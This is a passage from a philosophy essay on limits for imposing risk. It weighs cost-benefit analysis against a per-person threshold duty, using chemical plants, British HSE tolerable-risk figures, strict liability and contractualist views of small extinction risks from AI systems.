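The feasibility standard can give people less protection when the industry near them is less profitable. If each plant made only $2 million a year, the industry could not afford the tanks and the neighbours would have to live with the higher risk. They would be just as vulnerable as the neighbours of a more profitable industry, and it is hard to see why low profits should weaken an operator's duty to them. Keating replies that lawmakers designed the standard for industries such as cotton milling and oil refining, which they considered too embedded in the economy to give up. He accepts that the standard depends on that judgment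 being sound. So it may suit an established industry that supplies necessities, but a new product that few people need has no such claim to survive.

The tanks cost $3 million a year and prevent 0.03 deaths a year, which is $100 million per death prevented. If road engineers can save a life for $5 million, the same money spent on roads would save 0.6 lives a year, twenty times as many.

### Keating and his critics

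Because of calculations like this, many legal scholars think that only cost-benefit analysis is rational. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that feasibility analysis has no coherent basis in either a theory of well-being or a theory of duties. Barbara Fried calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for judging useful but risky acts. Cass Sunstein holds that evidence-based regulation must assess costs and benefits and quantify them as far as possible. Keating, who quotes all four, concedes that they are right on their own terms, since spending $3 million to prevent $150,000 worth of harm is a waste if everything has a price.

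Keating rejects those terms because they treat a society as if it were one person. Someone buying a car can sensibly weigh the price of a collision-avoidance system against her own safety, since she both pays for it and gets the protection. At the plant, the owners save money by leaving out the tanks, while the neighbours bear the danger. Keating imagines a man who wants the danger of climbing K2 without the exertion, so he fits his car with an external fuel tank that could make a minor collision fatal. A cost-benefit analyst would count the danger to other drivers, but would also weigh the man's enjoyment against it.

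Keating argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits because serious injury destroys agency. People need to see, move and think clearly whatever they want to do with their lives. The value of a benefit depends more on circumstances. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to a tennis champion but largely wasted on a law professor. An unrequested benefit can even be an imposition, as when somebody plays beautiful music outside a bedroom window and then sends a bill. Keating's longer treatment, *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), adds that looking for the optimal level of harm is as misguided as looking for the optimal level of murder.

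Keating relies on an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. During a match watched by tens of millions of people, transmitting equipment falls on a television technician. He is in agony and may die, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast for half an hour. If enough viewers would each pay a little to keep watching, leaving him there would pass an unrestricted cost-benefit analysis. Keating replies that the viewers' disappointment cannot outweigh the technician's suffering, however many viewers there are, and that only something of comparable importance could.

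This is convincing about the technician, but the plant is a harder case. Once the operator has fitted the valves, each neighbour faces a 5 in a million chance of death, which is grounds for a much weaker complaint than certain agony. Keating could reply that one of them will eventually die, and that this death will be as bad as the technician's. But the same is true of broadcasting. Over enough matches, somebody will die in a road accident while driving equipment to a stadium, and few people think this makes televised sport wrong. Keating avoids this conclusion by accepting a background level of risk, without which nobody could farm, build or drive. The priority of avoiding harm then applies only to significant risks, and his argument about agency does not establish how large a risk must be to count as significant.

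It also gives little guidance when precautions are themselves dangerous. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE 2025) discusses a site that stores less of a hazardous substance by taking "just-in-time" deliveries from road tankers. This makes the site safer but moves some of the risk to other people, and HSE requires the operator to offset that added risk against the benefit. Because people could die either way, somebody has to compare the number of possible deaths.

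The critics also claim too much. Keating cites Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argue that any policy that gives weight to fairness must sometimes make everybody worse off. At the plant, the tanks cost $300 a year per neighbour. If every neighbour would rather have the $300 than the tanks, that is a reason for the operator to pay them, with their consent, instead of installing the tanks. Orthodox cost-benefit analysis doesn't require this payment. It requires only that the winners gain enough to be *able* to compensate the losers, so the owners could leave out the tanks and keep the $3 million. The comparison with road safety has the same weakness unless somebody actually spends the money on roads.

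Sunstein's claim is more modest than Fried's, and a defender of the threshold duty can accept most of it. A regulator can estimate all the costs and benefits without letting the total decide every case. The regulator could reasonably use cost-benefit analysis to choose among precautions while refusing to let anyone's risk rise above a fixed limit.

### Sorting risks by kind

Steigleder thinks the kind of risk matters as well as its size. He calls a risk an F-risk (a risk to freedom) if a general ban on imposing it would restrict people too much, and a W-risk (a risk to well-being) if generally permitting it would leave those exposed with too little protection. People may generally impose F-risks on one another if they take the necessary precautions, but they need a special justification, such as consent, to impose W-risks.

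Some risks are F-risks because the possible harm is modest. The harm normally will not happen, and if it does, it is moderate and temporary, slight compared with what the agent would have to give up to prevent it, or almost fully compensable. A woman with a heavy cold is quite likely to infect somebody, but Steigleder doubts that she must isolate herself from her family and colleagues, although she should not sneeze on them. A reader may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she could buy another copy, but not if it is a first edition that the author dedicated to the owner's grandfather. Keating makes a similar distinction. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. He thinks a cost-benefit test was right there, because the shipowner could pay for the damage afterwards.

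A risk of killing someone can also be an F-risk, if the agent controls it well enough to be "sufficiently certain" that nobody will die. Driving is Steigleder's main example. A fast car can easily kill a pedestrian, but traffic rules and pavements make it possible, in principle, for an attentive driver to avoid hitting anyone who also follows the rules. If the driver stops paying attention, the journey becomes a W-risk. A parent rushing a badly injured child to hospital may exceed the speed limit, but only by as much as he can while still controlling the added danger. An ambulance may go faster because its siren warns other traffic.

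A more common defence of driving is that drivers all impose similar risks on one another. Steigleder rejects this defence because some pedestrians and cyclists never drive. His own account applies to them and to the young children Nozick worried about.

The appeal to each driver's control works less well for traffic as a whole. Suppose that 30 million people drive carefully, and that each still has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing a pedestrian, perhaps because a tyre bursts or a toddler runs into the road. Every driver can be confident that he will kill nobody, yet about 30 pedestrians will die each year. Steigleder notes that one car's exhaust fumes do no relevant damage to anyone's health but the fumes of all cars together do, and he classes that cumulative risk as a W-risk. The deaths that careful drivers cause seem to need the same treatment. They may be justifiable, because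 ambulances and food deliveries also use the roads and society can support the victims' families. But that justification rests on the value of road transport to everyone, including pedestrians, and only partly on the individual driver's control.

The phrase "sufficiently certain" also reintroduces a threshold. A driver with a 1 in a million chance of killing someone this year presumably meets the test, and one with a 1 in 100 chance does not. Steigleder gives no figure and says nobody should expect a list of criteria that answers every question precisely. His classification does settle who has to justify what. The plant's operator cannot compare himself to a careful driver if a failure could kill thousands of people, because Steigleder counts possible catastrophes as W-risks even when they appear controllable.

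### Risk per person and risk to society

British regulators publish figures for tolerable risk. In 1986, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issue guidelines on tolerable risks. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion about nuclear safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the resulting framework, which divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out risks in the top region whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons, and regards those in the bottom region as broadly acceptable. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of benefits such as jobs and electricity, on condition that the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

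HSE's upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society". These limits are generous. A person exposed to the public limit for 80 years has about a 1 in 125 chance of being killed, and a worker exposed to the higher limit for 40 years has about a 1 in 25 chance. Actual rates are usually far lower, such as 1 in 21,438 for construction workers in 1999/2000. The limits are also much higher than a risk that Stevens would call significant, but they mark the point at which an activity must normally stop, whereas a significant risk in Stevens's sense is one that OSHA may begin to regulate.

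HSE's reasons for combining several criteria bear directly on the dispute between Keating and his critics. Its "equity-based" criterion starts from everyone's unconditional right to a certain level of protection and is very close to the threshold duty. Used alone, it can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases and impose disproportionate costs. A criterion that only compares costs with benefits, however, sets no upper limit on anyone's risk. HSE therefore applies the equity-based criterion in the top region and relies mainly on costs and benefits below it. On this approach, the plant's risk is tolerable because it is a tenth of the public limit. The operator should fit the valves, which are worth more than they cost, but would have a good case against the tanks, which cost twenty times the value of the lives they would save.

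The average risk across a population can be low even when some people face a risk that breaches the duty. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from the use of gas was 1 in 1,510,000 across the population of Great Britain. A tenant whose landlord skipped the safety checks on the heating faced a much higher risk. The Health and Safety Executive therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in the greatest danger, who may be someone living off-site. This is right for a duty owed to each person separately, because other people's safe boilers do not protect the tenant.

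Limits on individual risk do not account for how many people might die at once. Suppose a second plant emits nothing harmful but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 10,000 of its neighbours. Each neighbour's risk is the same as at the first plant, and so is the expected number of deaths, 0.1 a year. But the first plant kills people one or two at a time, while the second would kill all 10,000 together. Criteria for "societal risk" are meant to capture this difference, but they are less settled than the individual limits. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith observe that the 2001 document clearly defines the boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on societal risk.

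Societal risk is also different from public alarm. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low. HSE calls this kind of reaction "societal concern". It considers such concern when it designs regulations, but tells operators to count only societal risk when they decide whether a precaution is worth its cost.

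The threshold duty may not support a separate limit on societal risk. If the operator owes the duty to each neighbour, a woman who might die alongside 9,999 others has the same claim as one who might die alone. An additional limit therefore needs another justification, such as the loss of a community or the lack of anyone left to help the survivors. These considerations become more important as the possible disaster approaches human extinction.

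### Deriving a number or choosing one

One way to derive t is from the background risk that Keating thinks everyone must accept. Suppose ordinary life gives each person a 1 in 5,000 chance of accidental death every year. If no plant may add more than 5% to that, t is 1 in 100,000. But the duty gives no basis for choosing 5% over 1% or 20%. And twenty new plants near the same town could each comply and together double everybody's risk. The pesticide law avoids this problem by limiting a person's aggregate exposure. That is a better interpretation of the minimum safety each person is owed, but somebody must then divide the permitted risk among the plants, and decide whether an old refinery has a better claim to it than a new battery factory. An individual operator's duty to his neighbours doesn't determine how to divide it.

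The gap between HSE's two upper limits raises the same difficulty. It makes sense to let workers face more risk than the public, since they are paid and have at least some choice, but their consent doesn't explain why the limit should be ten times higher instead of five or fifty. HSE describes its boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" and does not claim to have derived them. It also says that what people will tolerate varies between societies and between peace and war.

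The exact threshold has to be a political choice, but the duty limits what people may choose. They cannot set it so high that it permits Russian roulette, or so low that it forbids toasters. They cannot set a laxer limit for a poor district just because its residents have less influence. Those who impose a risk should not have the final word on how much is acceptable, which is a reason for outsiders to review the thresholds that AI companies write into their safety frameworks.

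Nozick's complaint that any particular number is arbitrary is then much weaker. No theory of rights implies that the speed limit outside a school should be 20 miles an hour instead of 19 or 21, but that does not excuse someone who drives past the school at 60. Where nobody has yet chosen a limit, as with many new technologies, the duty still rules out clearly excessive risks, but it does not settle whether an annual risk of 1 in 50,000 is acceptable when 1 in 100,000 is.

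## What changes when blame is left out

An operator can exceed a limit on risk without being careless. Suppose a careful engineer runs a chemical plant with 10,000 neighbours. According to every document in her office, each neighbour's yearly risk of death from the plant is 1 in 100,000, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But twelve years ago, a company laboratory tested the type of seal the plant uses and found that it cracks at the plant's operating temperature. On those results, each neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The laboratory later closed, and a clerk filed its results under a product the company no longer sells. The engineer once asked head office for every relevant safety record, and she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing from the thick file she received.

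People often treat three questions as one: whether it is wrong to run the plant, whether the engineer is at fault, and who should pay if the seals crack.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible". As Placani and Broadhead explain, someone can be responsible for an event because she caused it, because she holds a role that carries duties, like a supermarket's night manager who must keep the shelves full, or because she is liable for it. Hart took moral liability to include both deserving blame and being morally bound to make amends, and a person can owe amends without deserving blame. Similarly, the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's offence whether or not the employer was at fault.

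The threshold duty answers only the first question. To apply it, we need to know which information goes into the estimate of risk.

### Facts, beliefs and evidence

*Not knowing everything that matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out several senses of "wrong" that Derek Parfit distinguished in *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense replaces her actual beliefs with those the available evidence gives her decisive reason to hold. In the essay's example, a man throws a baby's candy into the dirt for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He has behaved badly judged by his beliefs, although he has in fact saved the baby's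 life.

The essay doubts that "wrong" has so many senses, but finds it no easier to defend the obvious alternative, that "wrong" has a single sense applied "given" different bodies of information. The threshold duty does not depend on which view is right, because it only has to specify one body of information.

The duty should not depend on the agent's beliefs, since an operator could then comply by being optimistic. The fact-relative reading, on which the duty depends on what would actually happen, has better defenders. Thomson imagined a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips his hallway switch. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, calls him Billy. One evening, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, flipping the switch releases a flash of electricity next door and badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson held that Billy had a duty not to flip the switch,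 while T. M. Scanlon and others think he was permitted to. Thomson's verdict takes Alice's injury seriously, but Billy could not have used it to decide what to do, since every other switch in the house looked just as safe.

A well-known medical case illustrates the same point. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient a drug that she knows will partly cure him. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell from her evidence which is which. A conscientious doctor would give the partial cure. But if the facts alone determine what she ought to do, she ought to give the complete cure, so she knowingly does wrong by giving the partial one. The review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this a problem for the fact-relative view, though not a decisive one. Kiesewetter adds that the argument works only against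 theories on which an act can be more or less wrong. A limit on risk is either met or exceeded, so its defender might avoid the objection.

A simpler reason to reject the fact-relative reading here is that it would turn a duty about risk into a duty not to cause harm, since someone who knew every fact about the seals would presumably know whether they would crack this year. The duty would then permit Russian roulette whenever the chamber was empty.

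### Whose evidence counts

That leaves the evidence, but the engineer's evidence differs from her company's. Michael Zimmerman, the philosopher who has defended the evidence-relative view at greatest length, holds that a person's obligations, and other people's rights against her, depend on the evidence available to her when she acts. According to the review of *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he describes "available" evidence as evidence that a person in some sense can, and in some sense ought to, use, but admits that he cannot say exactly what those senses are. In the engineer's case, the laboratory's results meet the first condition but not the second, because somebody at the company could fetch them this afternoon but nobody has any reason to.

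Kiesewetter thinks Zimmerman ties duty to the wrong evidence, because his view cannot explain advice. Suppose an inspector has read the laboratory's results, and the engineer asks him whether she may restart the plant on Monday. He should answer no, and that seems to be the true answer to her question. If her duty depended only on what she knew when she asked, he would be telling her something false for a good reason. Kiesewetter proposes that a duty to do something later depends on the evidence the person would have by then if she did everything she had decisive reason to do in the meantime. The inspector's advice can then be true, provided he passes on what he knows, and no one can escape a duty by skipping a safety review she ought to have carried out.

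It does not help with the misfiled results, because the engineer could do everything she had reason to do and still never see them. On Kiesewetter's view, she seems to do nothing wrong by running the plant.

European product liability law uses a wider standard. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault, but it has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that this includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew and whatever precautions were usual in its industry. The Commission had complained that the British version of the defence, which referred to what a producer of similar goods "might be expected" to discover, turned strict liability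 into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the complaint because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had interpreted the statute that way. It conceded that "accessible" would be hard to interpret and left that to national courts.

This wider standard, which counts all accessible evidence, suits the threshold duty better, at least for dangerous installations. The company controls its own archive and the neighbours cannot search it, so their safety should not depend on how well a clerk filed papers. An operator who knows the standard also has a reason to look further than its competitors do. The drawback is that an operator can breach the duty without having had any reason to suspect a problem. That would be intolerable if every breach deserved blame or punishment, but a breach of this duty need not. Running the plant is wrong because it breaches the company's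 duty to the neighbours. The engineer is not at fault, and perhaps nobody is, but the company should still pay if the seals crack.

Evidence can also mislead. If the laboratory's thermometer was faulty and the seals are sound, the results still count against running the plant until somebody discovers the mistake. Zimmerman accepts that Brenda may be justified in killing Alf in self-defence, even though he poses no threat to her, if all her evidence indicates that his behaviour puts her in grave danger. That is harder to accept than the claim that a company must sometimes close a harmless plant, since the plant can reopen.

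### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

The law has several ways of dealing with people who endanger others, and most of them depend on fault. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, explain the two main kinds of fault with the example of a car. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while someone who never bothered to have the brakes checked is negligent. Both show too little concern for other people's interests. Courts decide whether a precaution was reasonable by considering the foreseeable likelihood and severity of the harm, and how burdensome the precaution was.

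The engineer is neither reckless nor negligent, since she did not know about the danger and made the enquiries a careful person would make. Even when someone is at fault, a court needs some idea of how much risk is too much. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit is reckless and ask whether 15 is. The driver's state of mind cannot settle this. He may know that he is adding to the danger, but every driver adds some. Judgments about recklessness therefore presuppose some threshold of risk, and defining the threshold duty without reference to blame avoids circular reasoning.

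Strict liability comes closer to the duty. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. The water burst through disused shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but he had to pay for the damage. The principle was that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it contained, and is liable for the damage if it escapes, even if he was not at fault.

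American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for identifying them: how high the risk of harm is, how likely the harm is to be great, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, how unsuitable its location is, and how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community. None concerns the operator's character or intentions. The first two closely resemble the chance and severity of harm in the threshold duty, while the activity's value and how common it is might appear on the duty's list of justifications.

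However, a firm that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity may usually continue, as long as it pays for the damage. Suppose the danger at the engineer's plant is a single release of gas that would kill all 10,000 neighbours, and the chance of it is 1 in 1,000 each year. At $5 million per death, the damages would be $50 billion, so the neighbours' expected loss is $50 million a year. But a company with assets of $100 million and no insurance cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. If the plant makes a profit of $5 million, strict liability gives the owners little reason to close it, even after they find the laboratory's results. The threshold duty forbids them to run it, even before any gas escapes and however much the company could pay, because 1 in 1,000 is ten times the limit.

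The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also provide compensation only after damage has occurred. They apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly cover software. They keep the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. According to *Development risks defence in the digital age* (2024), legislators introduced that defence in response to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The paper questions whether the defence should survive now that more products contain AI. The directive's preamble (reproduced by Lexaris) allows member states to remove the defence for particular types of product when the public interest justifies it, without accusing any manufacturer of wrongdoing. If nobody could have discovered a danger, the threshold duty did not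 forbid imposing it, but it may still be fairer for the manufacturer to bear the loss than for the victim to do so.

### What the duty gains

A duty that doesn't depend on blame applies even to organisations whose members all behave decently. At the engineer's company, the laboratory's staff knew the seals would crack but not which plants used them, and the engineer knew which seals she had but not that they would crack. The clerk knew neither. If the neighbours had to find a guilty individual before they could object, they might have no complaint against anyone. But the company imposed the risk and held all the information, so the duty applies to it.

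The duty also applies to a firm under pressure from competitors. A manager who skips a safety test because a rival is about to launch may deserve less blame than one who skips it out of laziness. But her customers' neighbours are in just as much danger, and her excuse does not make the risk acceptable.

An inspector who relies on the duty can order the engineer to stop without calling her careless. The engineer is then more likely to cooperate, and the inspector does not have to investigate her motives while the plant is still running. If limits had to wait for proof of blame, they could come very late. Zimmerman thinks that blame depends on what people believe, and that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is culpable only if her ignorance results from something she did while believing it was wrong. He expects this to be rare, though he grants that how rare is an empirical question,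 which he does not try to settle. Harman (2019), in *Ethics Is Hard*, mentions the less demanding possibilities that a person might be to blame for failing to investigate, or for "motivated ignorance", where she believes something because she wants it to be true. These seem more plausible than Zimmerman's requirement, but motivated ignorance in particular is hard to prove.

### What it loses

The most obvious change is that a breach of the duty is no longer enough to justify punishment. It would be unjust to imprison an engineer whose plant endangers others through no fault of her own. The breach can justify closing the plant or refusing it a licence, and perhaps making the company pay compensation, but criminal penalties normally require a separate finding of fault. Fault is easier to establish once the engineer has been warned. She would be reckless, for example, if she restarted the plant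 after an inspector showed her evidence of the danger.

A second objection is that nobody can follow a duty that depends on inaccessible facts. This is correct, so the duty should not depend on them. Even a careful person, like the engineer with her incomplete file, will sometimes have no practical way to follow a duty based on accessible evidence. But she can follow it in most cases by looking for evidence and acting on what she finds, and regulators can apply it wherever they know more than she does.

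Some philosophers think that wrongness without blame is an empty idea. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that calling an act wrong implies that the person who did it ought to be punished, if only by his own conscience. Stephen Darwall similarly connects moral obligation with what people can hold one another accountable for. Mason (2023), in a doctoral thesis, analyses wrongness, permissibility and requirement in terms of blameworthiness, so a defender of the duty could not meet this objection by calling the engineer's act "impermissible" instead of "wrong".

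On Darwall's view, an act can be wrong because people would deserve blame for doing it without an excuse, even if this particular person has one. Somebody who had read the laboratory's results and ran the plant anyway would deserve blame, so the engineer's ignorance could count as her excuse. A critic might answer that ignorance is different from an excuse such as duress, because someone who knows about the danger is choosing a different act. The better reply is that a breach has consequences besides blame. The company must stop, warn the neighbours and check whether its other plants use the same seals, and if it refuses, others may compel it. Even if Mill's followers keep the word "wrong" for blameworthy acts, the neighbours would still have a claim that the plant stop running, which is the claim a limit on technology needs.

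### Whether to condemn AI developers

Critics of the AI industry disagree about whether to condemn the people who work in it. Some think anyone who helps build a system that could cause human extinction is taking part in a great evil, and that others should shun them until they resign. Leaders of AI companies have acknowledged the danger, so ignorance looks like a poor excuse. It can also seem insincere to warn that a company may kill everyone while staying friendly with its staff. Others reply that most staff believe they are doing good, that some took their jobs to make AI safer, and that denouncing people makes them stop listening. A third group would condemn the work without condemning the people who do it.

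Much of this dispute is about what individuals believe and why. On Zimmerman's account, a researcher who thinks the risk is negligible is probably not to blame for his work, even if the evidence is against him. But if he believes this because his salary depends on it, he may be guilty of motivated ignorance. Outsiders often cannot tell why he believes it, and he may not know himself.

A regulator does not have to find out whether a developer is blameworthy. Suppose two companies each want to deploy a system that, on the accessible evidence, has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the figure in Häggström's taxi example. One chief executive is indifferent to the danger. The other worries about it and sincerely believes that the world is safer with her company in the lead. The threshold duty gives the same reason for refusing both, because the people at risk have the same complaint against each.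 Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers of AI agents must test them extensively before deployment to avoid being negligent. A regulator can require those tests of every developer, however conscientious.

People can leave out blame and still disagree about the size of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in a billion will deny that either company is breaching the duty. People can also still condemn an executive who has lied about the danger, but the case for refusing his company permission would be just as strong if he had been honest.

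## Small chances of harm to everyone

Suppose a third company wants to deploy a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's chance of dying from it is one in a million, a hundredth of the yearly limit for a member of the British public. The Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of about one in a million as broadly acceptable. But Häggström calculates that, with 8 billion people exposed, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

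An ordinary hazard can have the same expected death toll as the AI system. Suppose everybody eats a food additive that gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. It will kill about 8,000 people, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. The AI system will very probably kill nobody, but otherwise it will kill everyone.

A threshold for each person's risk does not separate the additive from the AI system, just as it did not separate the two chemical plants. If t is 1 in 10,000 a year, the duty permits both. It would also permit a technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction every year. That is 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance that humanity dies out within a century. No individual would face more than the permitted risk, so it is unclear who could complain.

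### Prospects and outcomes

Philosophers have discussed small chances of harm to everyone mostly as a problem for contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) explains that one natural way to apply the theory is to find the person with the strongest complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Because this method does not add complaints together, the disappointment of millions of viewers at an interrupted broadcast cannot outweigh the complaint of a television technician trapped under his equipment.

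When nobody knows who will lose what, contractualists have to decide whether a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the act (the ex ante view) or on what actually happens to her (the ex post view). Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar all defend ex ante views. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection, so about 1,000 children will die.

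Frick would use the second vaccine. If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, then on a scale from 0 to 10 the first vaccine gives one of the children, Ann, a life worth 8, while the second gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the second vaccine, and so would every other child's guardian. The doctors could then tell any child's parents, even if the child died, that they had done what was best for that child on the evidence they had. An ex post contractualist looks instead at how each child ends up, and would use the first vaccine because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally reasoned this way, but later changed his mind and credited Frick.

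The ex post view may bring back the paralysis problem. Barbara Fried (2011) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that any workable rule for ordinary risky conduct must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one, the kind of trade-off contractualists set out to reject. If enough people fly, for instance, somebody will eventually die, and her complaint against aviation will be far stronger than anyone's complaint about having to take the train. Ex ante contractualists can reply that each person's small risk may be worth taking for what she gains from flying.

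But their view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You have to choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will slightly but permanently disfigure the hostages. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then requires you to let somebody die to spare 25 people a minor injury, although the only change is that you cannot see who it is.

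Steuwer avoids this result with a different ex ante view. Suppose the food additive kills only people with a rare gene, and 8,000 people have it. On his view, each of them can object to a 100% chance of death, even though nobody knows who they are. If the reaction is truly random, nobody can object to more than a one-in-a-million chance. This is more plausible than Frick's view, but it depends on there being real chance in the world and not just ignorance, and Rüger doubts that there is. A company that sold the additive without knowing how it kills also couldn't tell which of these complaints people had against it.

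### One gamble for everybody

The extinction case is hard for all these views. Steuwer shows why with examples, mostly from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States. The government can stop it either in a way that makes one man in Florida, Bob Johnson, lose his leg, or in a way that gives each of 40 million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of death. The risk to the Californians comes in three versions. In Wheel, a roulette wheel picks out one Californian and kills her. In Guns, a separate gun points at each person, and each gun has its own 1 in 40 million chance of firing. In Gas, which Steuwer adds, a cloud of gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in the state.

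| Case | Each Californian's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 0% |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 37% |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 99.9999975% |

In Wheel, ex post contractualists can protect the Californians because somebody is certain to die, and death is worse than losing a leg. But in Gas, even the Californian who fares worst has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, because all of them share the same fate. Her complaint is trivial compared with Bob's, so the government may release the gas. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists must give up the attractive principle that equal expected losses of life deserve equal treatment.

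On a global scale, an ex post contractualist would therefore treat the additive as a certain death for somebody and the AI system as a one-in-a-million chance of death for each person, and would be far stricter about the additive. Hardly anyone who worries about extinction would accept that ranking.

Attempts to repair the view don't help much here. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau counts a victim's full complaint only when it is certain that somebody will be harmed, so her proposal doesn't apply to the AI system. Victor Tadros thinks there is a special reason to avoid situations where harm is certain, but that also favours risking everyone's life over accepting some certain deaths. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die with her. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they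 live under. This may give better answers about vaccines, but each person still faces only a one-in-a-million risk from the AI system, and very probably nobody will be harmed.

An ex ante contractualist would accept the gamble at a disturbingly low price. At $5 million per prevented death, the figure used earlier for the chemical plant, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $5. If everyone on earth valued the AI system at $6, it would improve each person's prospects, so on this view nobody would have a complaint.

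### Adding complaints together

The obvious remedy is to add up the complaints, so that eight billion complaints about a one-in-a-million chance of death weigh as much as 8,000 deaths. But unrestricted addition would also let the football viewers outweigh the technician. Many philosophers therefore prefer partial aggregation, on which complaints add up only if each is serious enough compared with the complaints on the other side. On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia could matter more than preventing one death, but preventing any number of headaches could not.

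Steuwer argues that some chances of death are too small to count. Suppose you can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance trip that puts other people at a tiny risk of death. If such risks always counted, you would have to save the other patient for that reason alone, which seems wrong. He does allow small complaints to add up when they compete with complaints of similar strength.

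That is enough for many technologies. If the AI system gives each user a benefit worth a few dollars, that benefit is about as small as the risk to each person, so we can add up both the benefits and the risks. The company then has to show that the total benefit justifies 8,000 expected deaths. If the system would cure a fatal disease, Steuwer's condition fails, because each patient's claim is much stronger than a complaint about a one-in-a-million risk. Partial aggregation therefore gives people the least protection from risk when a technology promises the greatest benefits to some individuals.

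In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) argues that theories based on individual complaints can make numbers matter without directly counting them, and can support partial aggregation. Frick is more pessimistic. In one of his examples, a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead reduce 100 future miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, although improving the mine would save two lives on average. But he thinks rescuing Jones would be a mistake if there were 1,000 future miners and 20 expected deaths at stake. He concedes that contractualism must be combined with other principles, such as concern for the total loss of life.

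Rüger objects that this is ad hoc, and that ex post contractualists could borrow the same principles. He is right that it makes the theory less distinctive. But a defender of the threshold duty need not claim that it is the whole of morality, and if another principle can apply when 20 deaths are expected, one can also apply when 8,000 are.

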